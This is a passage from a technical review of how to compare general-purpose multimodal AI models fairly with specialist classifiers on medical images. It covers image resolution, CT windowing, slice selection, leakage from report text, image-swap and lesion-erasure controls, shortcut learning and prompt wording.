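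A fracture line 6 pixels wide in the original would be about 2 pixels wide in GPT-4o's copy and less than one pixel wide in the classifier's. The general-purpose models therefore had the advantage in resolution in the wrist study. Even a small wrist image of 700 × 1,000 pixels, which GPT-4o's software would not resize, has nearly eight times as many pixels as the classifier's copy. The classifier still performed better, so resolution can't explain its lead.

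Default limits on image size also change from one model to the next. GPT-5.4 shrinks a picture to at most 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels unless the user asks for more, GPT-5.5 allows 10,000, and GPT-6 Astra keeps almost any picture at its original size. Rerunning an old script with a newer model therefore changes the picture too, and some of the improvement may come from the extra pixels. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects an oversized picture instead of shrinking it, so the user can easily notice when a picture is too large.

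Shrinking matters even more when a model has to draw a box. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide says that Claude gives coordinates on the shrunken picture. For an older Claude model and the radiograph above, every coordinate would be about half its value on the original, so even a perfect box would land in the wrong place unless the researchers scaled it back up. The wrist study's methods section describes no such correction, though whether the boxes needed one depends on the size of each image and how the prompt asked for coordinates. A missing correction could account for some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's very low overlap scores, but not for its yes-or-no answers.

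### Brightness

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which hold the pixel values and a header with details about the patient and the scan. The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces accept ordinary picture formats such as PNG and JPEG, so someone has to convert the scan first. The conversion removes the header, which can include the physical size of a pixel. The general-purpose models don't receive file names either, so they didn't get each child's age and sex, which are in the names of the wrist files.

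The conversion usually also reduces the number of grey levels. Nagy, Janisch and colleagues (2022), in *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning*, explain that radiographs typically have 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels. They stretched these values over the 65,536 levels of a 16-bit PNG, which loses nothing. An ordinary 8-bit picture has only 256 levels, so every 16 neighbouring levels become one, and a faint difference between two areas can disappear.

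Haupt and colleagues sent the 16-bit greyscale files without converting them first, and OpenAI's guide doesn't cover this format. If the software divides every value by 257, it produces a normal 8-bit picture, but if it cuts off every value above 255, nearly the whole wrist turns white. The general-purpose models probably received recognisable wrist images, because many of their boxes were in plausible places, such as on growth plates. Nagy and colleagues supply a script that converts the files to 8 bits, and using it would have removed the doubt about this.

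CT scans lose more, because they cover a much wider range of values. Their unit is the Hounsfield unit (HU), which measures how strongly a tissue weakens X-rays, written $\mu$, relative to water and air:

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \cdot \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

Air is at −1,000, water is at 0 and dense bone can exceed 1,000. To make a picture, someone chooses a window with a centre $c$ and a width $w$. Everything below the window becomes black and everything above it becomes white. Values inside the window get a grey level of

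$$g = 255 \cdot \frac{\text{HU} - (c - w/2)}{w}$$

No single CT window works for every organ. Suppose a tumour at 60 HU sits in a liver at 100 HU. *RIQE* (2026), which describes a way to measure CT image quality, uses a window from −1,000 to 1,000 HU, where the tumour and the liver are only 5 grey levels apart. The abdomen window in *RadAgent* (2026), a system that reads chest CTs with software tools, has a centre of 60 HU and a width of 350 HU. It separates them by 29 levels but turns healthy lung, at around −850 HU, completely black.

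Making the lowest value in a scan black and the highest white can leave much of the grey range unused. In *RIQE*'s collection, GE scanners fill about a fifth of each slice with the value −3,024, as padding outside the scanned area. If the brightest bone is at 1,000, half of the grey levels go to values below air, where there is no tissue.

A specialist model can avoid these losses by taking Hounsfield units directly, or its developers can tune the window to the task. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) found that a narrow window chosen for the task improved the outlining of liver tumours. A general-purpose model gets only what the researchers put in the picture, so using one wide window for every image favours the specialist. Choosing a window to suit each question helps the general-purpose model, but also gives it a hint about where to look.

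Showing several windows is a reasonable compromise. Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, showed the models every chest CT slice twice, once in a lung window and once in a window for the soft tissue between the lungs. MRI has no fixed scale like Hounsfield units, so for brain scans they set black and white to the lowest and highest values in each scan after excluding the most extreme 0.5% at either end.

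How the picture is drawn matters too, as the gap between contours and blended images in the image-alignment study showed.

### Views and slices

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, often hundreds of them. Erickson and Salehi left out the top and bottom tenth of each scan and took one slice every 5 mm from the rest, up to 48 slices. They sent each slice as a separate request and combined the answers. One hundred chest CTs took 4,772 requests.

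Many studies give general-purpose models far fewer slices than specialist models. *ReVision3D* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen general-purpose models on finding tumours and other lesions in abdominal CTs, giving them eight evenly spaced slices per patient. The paper's own model, a small multimodal model fine-tuned for the task, received a slice every 5 mm. The table shows the share of lesions each model found with at most one false alarm per two patients.

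| Model | Slices | Liver | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 32% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, image encoder unchanged | every 5 mm | 19% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned, image encoder adapted | every 5 mm | 79% | 83% |

Lee and colleagues note that the eight slices "exposed" every liver lesion of at least 1 mL, but they count a lesion as exposed if a slice passes within 5 mm of it, even if the slice doesn't show the lesion. A round lesion of 1 mL is about 12 mm across, so if the slices are 20 mm apart, the chance that one of them cuts through it is only about 60%.

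The missing slices still don't seem to be the main reason for the gap on liver lesions. Adapting the image encoder mattered more than adding slices. When Lee and colleagues picked slices using the lesions' known positions, no general-purpose model found more than 43% of the lesions. The fine-tuned model with the unchanged encoder found only 19%, even though it was given the same dense set of slices as the best fine-tuned model.

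*CardioLens* (2026) tested how the choice of slices affects performance, using heart MRI from a hospital's private archive. Its 24 models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers picked slices at random, by rules from radiologists, or with a network trained to find the relevant ones. The choice typically changed performance by only about 1%. But most of the models scored below 30% on diagnosis, and a model that can't interpret a slice gains little from a better one, so the choice could matter more for a stronger model.

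*XGLASS* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Two medical multimodal models had higher F1 scores when its software preselected chest CT slices than when they screened all the slices. But the researchers computed F1 only over the slices that the models inspected, and preselected slices are more likely to show disease. A model with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have an F1 of 0.40 if 10% of its slices showed disease and 0.74 if half did, even though it was no better at reading a slice. Preselection may still be useful, but this measure can't separate its benefit from the effect of changing the mix of slices.

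Sending more slices can also mean sending fewer pixels of each. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) compared three slices at right angles to each other with a single picture of 20 slices in a grid. On questions about where things are in the body, all three models it tested did better on average with the three slices. A grid of 20 slices, each 512 × 512 pixels, would be 2,560 × 2,048 pixels. GPT-5.4's default setting would shrink that to about 1,760 × 1,408, leaving each slice with less than half its pixels. The three slices also showed the body from three directions, so the result doesn't prove that resolution was the cause.

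Grids are no longer necessary for most scans. A CT of 300 slices in two windows makes 600 pictures. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 pictures per request, and Anthropic accepts 600 for most of its models, although request size limits can apply first. OpenAI warns in its guide that its models are unsuitable for interpreting specialised images such as CT scans, and Anthropic gives a similar warning for CT and MRI.

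### Text that comes with the image

A radiology record contains text written before and after the radiologist reads the image. The indication, which is the reason for the scan, is written before and might mention a cough or a history of heart failure. The radiologist writes the findings and the impression (the overall conclusion) after reading the image, so they can contain the answer.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, used 15,000 chest X-ray examinations with two images each to measure how much this matters. They used 12,253 for training, 1,398 for validation and 1,349 for testing. The task was to predict five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They extracted features from the images with one existing network and from the text with another, then trained small classifiers on those features.

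| Input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Indication only | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression only | 0.979 |
| Findings and impression, with key terms hidden | 0.973 |
| Two images, findings and impression | 0.953 |

The text model scored almost perfectly from the findings and impression because a program called CheXbert had extracted the reference labels from those same two sections. Hiding the names of the five findings, along with synonyms and typical descriptions, did little to stop the model from recovering the labels, because it could still infer them from the rest of the report. Adding the images to the full report even lowered the score.

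The indication scored higher than two images, but the image network had learned only from everyday photographs, and Shahid and Iqbal didn't train it further. A good chest X-ray model would probably have done better. Only seven of the test indications directly mentioned any of the five findings, and hiding those words barely changed AUROC. The indication works more like a doctor's prior knowledge, since a patient with heart failure is more likely to have fluid around the lungs. Some circularity may remain because radiologists normally read the indication too, and it may influence what they report.

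In *CheXFuse*, Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a simpler task, sorting chest X-ray examinations into normal and abnormal. On 211 test cases, an image-only model had an accuracy of 70.5%. A text-only model that read the findings section reached 95.3%, and 94.9% after the researchers hid many of the phrases that reveal the answer. A normal report might begin "The lungs are clear", which is strong evidence that the examination is normal. Even with "clear" hidden, a short report that lists the lungs, heart and bones in standard sentences looks like a normal one. Their best model combined image and text and reached 95.7%, which was not significantly better than text alone. Raju and colleagues state that their experiment doesn't simulate reading an X-ray before a report exists.

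General-purpose models are good at reading reports too. In Erickson and Salehi's tests, Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model with downloadable weights, looked for the same 18 findings in chest CT reports and in scans. Its AUROC was 0.992 on the reports and 0.668 on the scans. The patients only partly overlapped, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Here too, the labels came from the reports.

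Written findings included with an image can leak the answer and reverse a comparison. Suppose a specialist model is right 85% of the time from images, while a general-purpose model is right 70% of the time from images and 95% of the time from reports. If both get the same case file, including the findings, the specialist uses only the image and scores 85%. The general-purpose model can score 95% by using the text, although it is much worse at reading the image.

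Radiographs also sometimes have names, dates or notes written into the pixels, which a general-purpose model may be able to read. Because automatic text recognition was too unreliable, Nagy and colleagues checked every wrist image by eye and blacked out potentially identifying text in 97 of them. The "L" and "R" side markers remain, but they don't reveal a fracture.

### Strict equality or each model's best normal input

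Researchers can make the input fair in two ways. They can give both models the same pixels, slices and text, or they can give each model the input a competent user would give it in routine work.

Strict equality is the right rule for testing which model gets more out of the same evidence, but the choice of shared format can favor one model. A 299 × 299 pixel image suits a classifier trained at that size but deprives a general-purpose model of detail. Using eight 8-bit slices instead puts a specialist built for whole CT scans at a disadvantage, and it may fail for reasons that would never arise in a hospital.

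A hospital choosing between two systems should care more about how each model performs on its best normal input than about how both perform on identical input. But researchers may spend weeks tuning the intensity windows for their own specialist model, then export the general-purpose model's images with whatever settings are at hand. They can reduce this problem by choosing both formats before the test, using images that aren't in the test set.

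Preparing the input also takes work, and in most comparisons people do all of it before the general-purpose model is given anything. *Solve the Missing First Step* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models folders of raw medical data and asked them to find the right files, convert them to pictures and organise the labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 48.6% of the samples, or 63.5% when the researchers generated several complete attempts and kept the best one. Mistakes with labels, as well as with pictures, lowered these figures. Gemini 3 Flash had also drafted the reference answers, which people then checked, so its lead over the other models may be overstated.

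Under either rule, the findings and impression have to be left out if the question is how well a model reads images. The indication is allowed, since a doctor would have it too, but both models should get it where possible. Specialist models can use text as well. Shahid and Iqbal's image classifier improved from 0.694 to 0.780 when they added the indication. If the specialist can't use text, testing the general-purpose model with and without the indication shows how much of its score comes from the text.

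Testing under both rules often takes little extra work, because a general-purpose model needs no retraining to accept a smaller picture. In the wrist study, this would have meant sending the three general-purpose models the 299 × 299 copies as well as the originals. Any difference between a model's two scores would show how much the extra pixels helped.

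## Whether the answer comes from the image

A general-purpose model gets a question along with the image, while an image-only classifier gets just the image. The question "Is there a pneumothorax in this chest X-ray?" names one finding (air that has leaked around the lung), and in some test sets nearly every finding named in a question is present. An exam question may also give the patient's age, the symptoms and a few possible answers. A model can score well from this text without using the image, so two models with equal accuracy may differ a lot in how well they read images.

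Researchers use several controls to find out where the answers come from:

- a constant answer, which is the score for giving every image the same answer and needs no model at all
- a text-only control, in which a model gets the question without the image
- a blank image, random noise or an unrelated photograph in place of the medical image
- a swap, which keeps the question but replaces the image with another patient's
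- masking or erasing, which hides the diseased area and leaves the rest of the image alone.

### Removing the image

In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 233 questions from Japan's radiology board exam, with and without the images. Each question had five options, so guessing would score just under 20%.

| Model | With images | Text only | p-value |
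|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72% | 67% | 0.13 |
| o4-mini | 70% | 65% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 59% | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 59% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 48% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 44% | 0.58 |

OpenAI's o3 ranked first, but it could answer two thirds of the questions from the text alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from the images, with 25 more correct answers. Only its gain is clearly more than chance, since GPT-4.5's would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models. o3 may still have used the images, since it got 12 more questions right with them, but 233 questions are too few to tell a gain of that size from luck. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

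The wording of a text-only test also affects the scores. Hirano and colleagues told the models that no images would be provided. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when told to guess without an image than when asked the same question as if an image were attached. When asked the second way, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described a nonexistent image more than 60% of the time on average. If the 2025 models behaved similarly, the text-only scores in the table are too low, and the images helped less than it seems.

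Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks when the images were removed and the models weren't told they were missing. The medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range. But this percentage includes lucky guesses. If a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with images and guesses at random without them, it scores 50% and so keeps 71% of its accuracy, even though it learned nothing from the text. Reporting accuracy with and without images, along with the score for guessing, avoids this problem.

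Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. It scored higher on the test questions than all the leading multimodal models, and over 10% higher than radiologists on average, without access to any images. The comparison with the multimodal models was unequal because they had no such training. Still, the result shows that a model can learn from labelled examples to use patterns in the questions that reveal many of the answers. A medical multimodal model fine-tuned on such questions could therefore beat GPT or Gemini without being any better at reading X-rays.

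The right control for a fine-tuned model is a copy fine-tuned without the images. *MedProb* (2026) used a similar control for probes, small classifiers trained to answer medical questions from a multimodal model's internal numbers. Probes trained with a black square in place of every image still got 67% to 68% of answers right. Probes trained with the proper images did better, so the images helped, but the black-square probes had learned a lot from the labelled questions alone.

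*LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) removed the images only for models it had not fine-tuned, because fine-tuning can change how much a model relies on the text. That seems a good reason to test the fine-tuned models without images too. Its results also show that the fall in accuracy after removing images can be misleading. Two of its models scored 21.9% without images, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position. Their accuracy therefore fell partly because that position was correct less than a quarter of the time.

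### Swapping in another patient's image

The chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, which found that LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, used nearly all of these controls. It tested eight systems with downloadable weights: three general-purpose models, two medical multimodal models, two systems given only the question, and one given only the image. The image-only system was the closest to a specialist, though fairly simple. It used RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays without labels. Lotfinia and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on its output for each finding.

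The 2,548 yes-or-no questions were in three groups. The first group had 1,400 questions about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750. Another 452 asked about findings that a radiologist had marked with a box, so the right answer was always "yes". The remaining 696 quoted a sentence from a report and asked if it described the image accurately, and 576 of these sentences contained a deliberate error.

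For the questions about findings, Lotfinia and colleagues then swapped the radiograph in two ways. The same-label swap used a radiograph from another patient with the same label for the finding (present or absent). The opposite-label swap used one from a patient with the opposite label. A model that reads images correctly should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

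Suppose a model was right about 10 radiographs. It keeps 8 of those answers after the same-label swap and changes 5 after the opposite-label swap. Two answers out of 10 changed even though the label stayed the same, so Lotfinia and colleagues subtract that rate:

$$\underbrace{50\%}_{\text{changed, opposite label}} - \underbrace{(100\% - 80\%)}_{\text{changed, same label}} = 30 \text{ points}$$

A model that always answers "yes" changes no answers after either swap, so it scores 0. A model that flips a coin changes about half of its answers after each swap, so it also scores 0. This number is the audit's "swap specificity premium", listed in the table as the swap score.

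| System | Accuracy | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
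| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings, because it can't process text. Some swap scores differ slightly from those in the other columns because a few answers were missing.

MedGemma 27B, without any images, was more accurate than two models that were given them, Mistral Small 4 and LLaVA-Med-7B. It declined to answer 251 of the sentence questions, and the table leaves those questions out. Counting all its missing answers as wrong would lower its accuracy to 49.8%, which is still higher than that of either model.

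It did this by answering "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On the group where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma 4 26B, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On the mixed group, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% for always answering "no". Its balanced accuracy on all the questions that required the image was 53.0%, about 10 points below Gemma 4 26B's.

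Lotfinia and colleagues stress that even the four systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. Those answers didn't necessarily come from the question, because a model can also keep its answer by misreading the new image. RAD-DINO, which never gets a question, still kept 40% of its correct answers.

The swap score also adds less to balanced accuracy than it seems to. It equals twice the balanced accuracy on the replacement images, minus 100%. On the original images, Qwen3-VL-32B's balanced accuracy for the questions about findings was 62.3%, which corresponds to a swap score of 24.6, close to the actual 22.7. If a test asks each question about patients with and without the finding, balanced accuracy is therefore enough to identify a model whose answers don't depend on whether the finding is present, as it was for GPT-4o in the wrist study.

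The two separate rates can distinguish models with similar balanced accuracy. LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral Small 4 both have a balanced accuracy near 50%, but LLaVA-Med-7B never changed a correct answer. Mistral Small 4 changed about 14% of its correct answers when the label stayed the same and 15% when it was reversed, so the image affected its answers, but the changes had little to do with the finding.

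On 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital, each system behaved as it had before, whether it used the image, ignored it or responded to it erratically.

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every radiograph with a single noise image, and then with a single photograph of a cat. Gemma 4 26B declined to answer most of the questions paired with the cat, often with the explanation that the image showed no chest. Whenever Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-VL-32B or MedGemma 1.5 4B answered a question about findings, the answer was "no". RAD-DINO's classifiers answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions with the noise image and 84.0% with the cat.

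The specialist's poor result is weak evidence of how it reads X-rays. The image was the same every time and there were only 14 different questions about findings, so RAD-DINO gave at most 14 separate answers to each picture. It has no option to decline a question, and it had never been trained on anything like a cat. Its result is still a concern for a hospital where the wrong file might reach the software.

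The choice of replacement also changes the result. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings and kept 64% of its correct answers. With noise or the cat, it never answered "yes", so it kept only its correct "no" answers, which were at most 41% of the total. The share of accuracy a model keeps "without the image" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what, if anything, replaced it.

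Two radiologists read 200 of the cases, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw the images at 512 × 512 pixels and the systems at 224 × 224, which probably widened the gap.

The two radiologists and a third also read 80 cases in which the finding was always present. The three scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while the text-only MedGemma scored 83.8% and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered "yes", scored 100%. Testing only patients with the disease could therefore make LLaVA-Med-7B appear to outperform radiologists.

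### Hiding the finding

A swap changes everything in the picture, including the patient's build and any tubes or wires. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used a black rectangle to cover only the area a radiologist had marked. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma 1.5 4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma 4 26B's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. A rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed only 3% to 10%.

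RAD-DINO changed just 6.3% of its correct answers when the marked area was covered, although it had the highest accuracy and swap score. It may have used signs of disease elsewhere in the image, or something unrelated to the disease. The figure may also be low because the test counts only changes from "yes" to "no". If covering the lesion lowers a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer stays "yes" at a threshold of 0.5. The answers that RAD-DINO changed did have a lower average confidence, 69% against 91% for those that stayed the same.

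A model that keeps its answer after masking isn't necessarily guessing, either. The two radiologists, told to judge masked images from the rest of the picture, changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers. Many boxes also missed the main site of the finding. Two radiologists checked 120 boxes, and one rated only 58 as accurate, the other 47.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made the change less obvious by using software to fill the lesion area to match its surroundings instead of blacking it out. They also made a control edit for each image, filling an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. The images included colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and brain MRI.

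The evidence sensitivity gap is the share of erased images on which the model no longer reports the lesion, minus the same share for the control edits. An "absent" answer and a referral to a doctor both count as not reporting it. Gemini 4 Argon stopped reporting the lesion on 58.9% of the erased images and about 12% of the control images, a gap of 0.47. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects any editing.

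The table shows six of the nine commercial models they tested, along with their own MedScope-4B, a small model fine-tuned on images edited this way.

| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a lesion in lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.33 |
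| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.27 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.76 |

The commercial models are nearly level in the first column, but differ by 20 points in how often they reported a lesion that had been erased. Their answers didn't come from the question alone. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a lesion, and all asked for a better image. This differs sharply from Asadi and colleagues' finding that models invented pictures. The models Gurram and colleagues tested are newer, which may explain the difference, but the prompt also listed asking for a better image as a possible reply.

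Something still in the picture must have prompted the "yes" answers, and sometimes it was the lesion itself. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The commercial models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%) on the 20 images the two doctors judged free of it. This is strong evidence that the problem is real, though the sample is small and the doctors' review is unfinished. The models also reported only 27% of the erased polyps when asked about a polyp, compared with 52% when asked about any abnormality, but in the second case they could have been responding to something else in the picture.

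MedScope-4B's large lead mostly disappeared on unedited images. Gurram and colleagues used 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without. On an equivalent measure, MedScope-4B scored 0.24, the same as its base model, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.47. In a set of X-rays from new sources, MedScope-4B also missed the pneumothorax in all 48 that showed one. A model can learn to pass a test with erased lesions without getting better at reading ordinary images.

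A later version, which also trained on unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays, scored 0.61 on pairs from a hospital that supplied no training images. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.53 on the same pairs, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Specialist models take shortcuts too

An image-only classifier can't take hints from a question, but it can take them from parts of the image unrelated to the disease. Gurram and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers relied on the hospital an image came from, or on markings on the skin, instead of signs of disease. Lotfinia and colleagues also mention marks left by the scanner as a possible source of such hints.

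Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *RadEdit* (2023) discusses the well-known problem that classifiers trained to find a pneumothorax learn to look for the drain, and do much worse on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Ordinary test sets hardly reveal this because images of such patients are rare, making up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays.

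In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 radiographs, 200 show a pneumothorax. Of those 200 patients, 150 already have a drain, and so do 10 of the other 800. A classifier that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 99% and a balanced accuracy of 87%. It would miss all 50 untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

The swap test wouldn't expose this classifier. Its answers depend on the image, so its swap score would be about 74, far above any system in the audit. *RadEdit* instead uses an image-editing model to remove the pneumothorax and leave the drain in place. If the edit worked, a classifier that still answers "yes" is probably relying on the drain.

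The systems in the audit may also have used shortcuts like this. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the swapped radiographs only by finding, so a frontal X-ray taken from the front might replace one taken from the back. X-rays taken from the front mostly come from portable machines, which are used for sicker patients. When all the radiographs for a question had the same view, the swap scores of the four systems that used the image ranged from 16 to 34, instead of 23 to 42. These were different questions, so the view may not explain the whole drop.

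### Which controls both models need

Every comparison should report what a constant answer would score on the same test set. Researchers can also run the image swaps on both models, as long as both get the same replacement images. The swaps require only labels and final answers, so they work for GPT, Gemini and Claude, even though Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. Running both swaps in a study with 200 patients would take only 400 more answers from each model.

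For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent of an opposite-label swap is replacing the image with one that fits a different option. Gurram and colleagues describe a 2025 test of this kind by Gu and colleagues, in which clinicians checked that each new image supported the new answer. Gu and colleagues also removed the images from questions chosen because they require an image, and most models still scored well above chance.

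A text-only control applies only to models that read text, so it's fair to omit it for an image-only classifier, which has no question to exploit. Both the classifier and the general-purpose model can use hints from the rest of the image, so researchers should test both on images with the finding erased and on images with the matching control edits. They should record the classifier's score on each image as well as its yes-or-no answer, because an edit can change the score without pushing it across the threshold.

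Images with the finding erased take more work than swaps, because specialists have to check whether the finding is gone. Unedited images of the same patient with and without the finding, such as two frames from one colonoscopy, avoid this problem. They also don't favour a model that has trained on edited images.

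## Prompts, examples and reasoning settings

In the wrist study, GPT-4o answered "yes" far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although both received the same instruction and radiographs. The study used only one prompt, so it can't show how much of this difference came from the wording.

The prompt is part of the system under test, just as training settings are part of a classifier. A sentence in a prompt can push a general-purpose model towards "yes", much as the extra weight on pneumonia images raised CheXNet's scores. The prompt and the settings sent with it determine:

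- the role the model should take, such as a radiologist or an emergency doctor
- what each label means
- whether the model may say that it is unsure
- the format of the answer
- any labelled example images
- how much the model reasons before answering
- any tools it can use, such as one that enlarges part of the image.

A researcher who has screening in mind might write this prompt for the wrist radiographs:

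> You are an emergency doctor. A missed fracture could harm this child. Does the radiograph show any sign of a fracture, however subtle? Answer yes or no.

Another researcher might think of a radiologist's final report:

> You are a radiologist writing the final report. Answer yes only if you can see a definite break in the bone. Growth plates are not fractures. Otherwise, answer no.

The screening prompt pushes the model towards "yes". The report prompt pushes it towards "no", and may even rule out the wrist study's many buckle fractures, which show no definite break. Here is how one model might do with each prompt on 100 children, half of them with a fracture (the numbers are invented):

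| Prompt | "Yes" with a fracture | "Yes" without | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Final report | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 50% | 84% | 67% |

The model is about equally good at telling the two groups apart with either prompt. Changing the wording mostly moved its operating point, as changing the threshold would for a classifier. The trained classifier in the wrist study had a sensitivity of 75%, so a paper that compared only sensitivity could rate the general-purpose model as better or worse than the classifier, depending on the prompt.

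### Rewording the question

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when the question is reworded. They collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and had GPT-4 write several paraphrases of each. GPT-5-mini then removed any paraphrase that could have a different yes-or-no answer from the original, which left 92,856. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 458 of the 500 decisions it checked, but no human experts did a formal check.

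The flip rate is the share of paraphrased questions that a model answers differently from the original. On the American X-rays, it ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of MedGemma 4B to 36.8% for RadFM, another medical multimodal model. The standard MedGemma 4B had a rate of 6.7%. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 19.3% and 22.8%, but they answered only the 500 questions that had caused the most flips in other models, so their figures aren't comparable with the rest.

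Even a low flip rate adds up over several paraphrases. The American questions had an average of 2.7 paraphrases each. If flips were independent, a rate of 6.7% would mean that about 17% of questions had at least one flip.

Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", changed 6% to 8% of answers, while changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or a similar wording changed 25% to 35%. Some of the changed answers in the second case may be reasonable, because "any sign" can suggest that weaker evidence is enough for a "yes".

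To investigate why rewording a question can change a model's answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal numbers into thousands of features. In MedGemma 4B, they found a feature that was strongly active for formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and nearly inactive for casual ones ("Does this show a big heart?"). The model leaned towards "no" when the feature was active and towards "yes" when it wasn't. In 158 cases where rewording had flipped the answer, undoing the change in this feature reversed 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average, and restored the original answer in 23 cases. The feature therefore partly explains the effect of rewording in this one model.

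A simple remedy is to rewrite every question in the same form: "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" In one of their tests, this reduced MedGemma 4B's flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Perfect rewriting would have made all versions of a question identical and brought the flip rate close to zero, so many differences must have remained.

A model that always answers "yes" never flips, so a low flip rate does not show that a model is accurate. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can also hide flips. They tested two medical multimodal models and their related general-purpose models on finding brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer. Each of the four tasks used 100 fixed images, half of them positive. The researchers asked about each image in six ways, with and without the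 instruction "Answer in one word", for a total of 19,200 answers.

The table shows the number of correct answers on the 100 chest X-rays with the one-word instruction. Gemma's refusals, including answers too vague to classify, are in brackets. The other models almost never refused here.

| Wording | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 (6) | 56 | 50 | 50 |
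| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 (1) | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 (0) | 70 | 55 | 50 |
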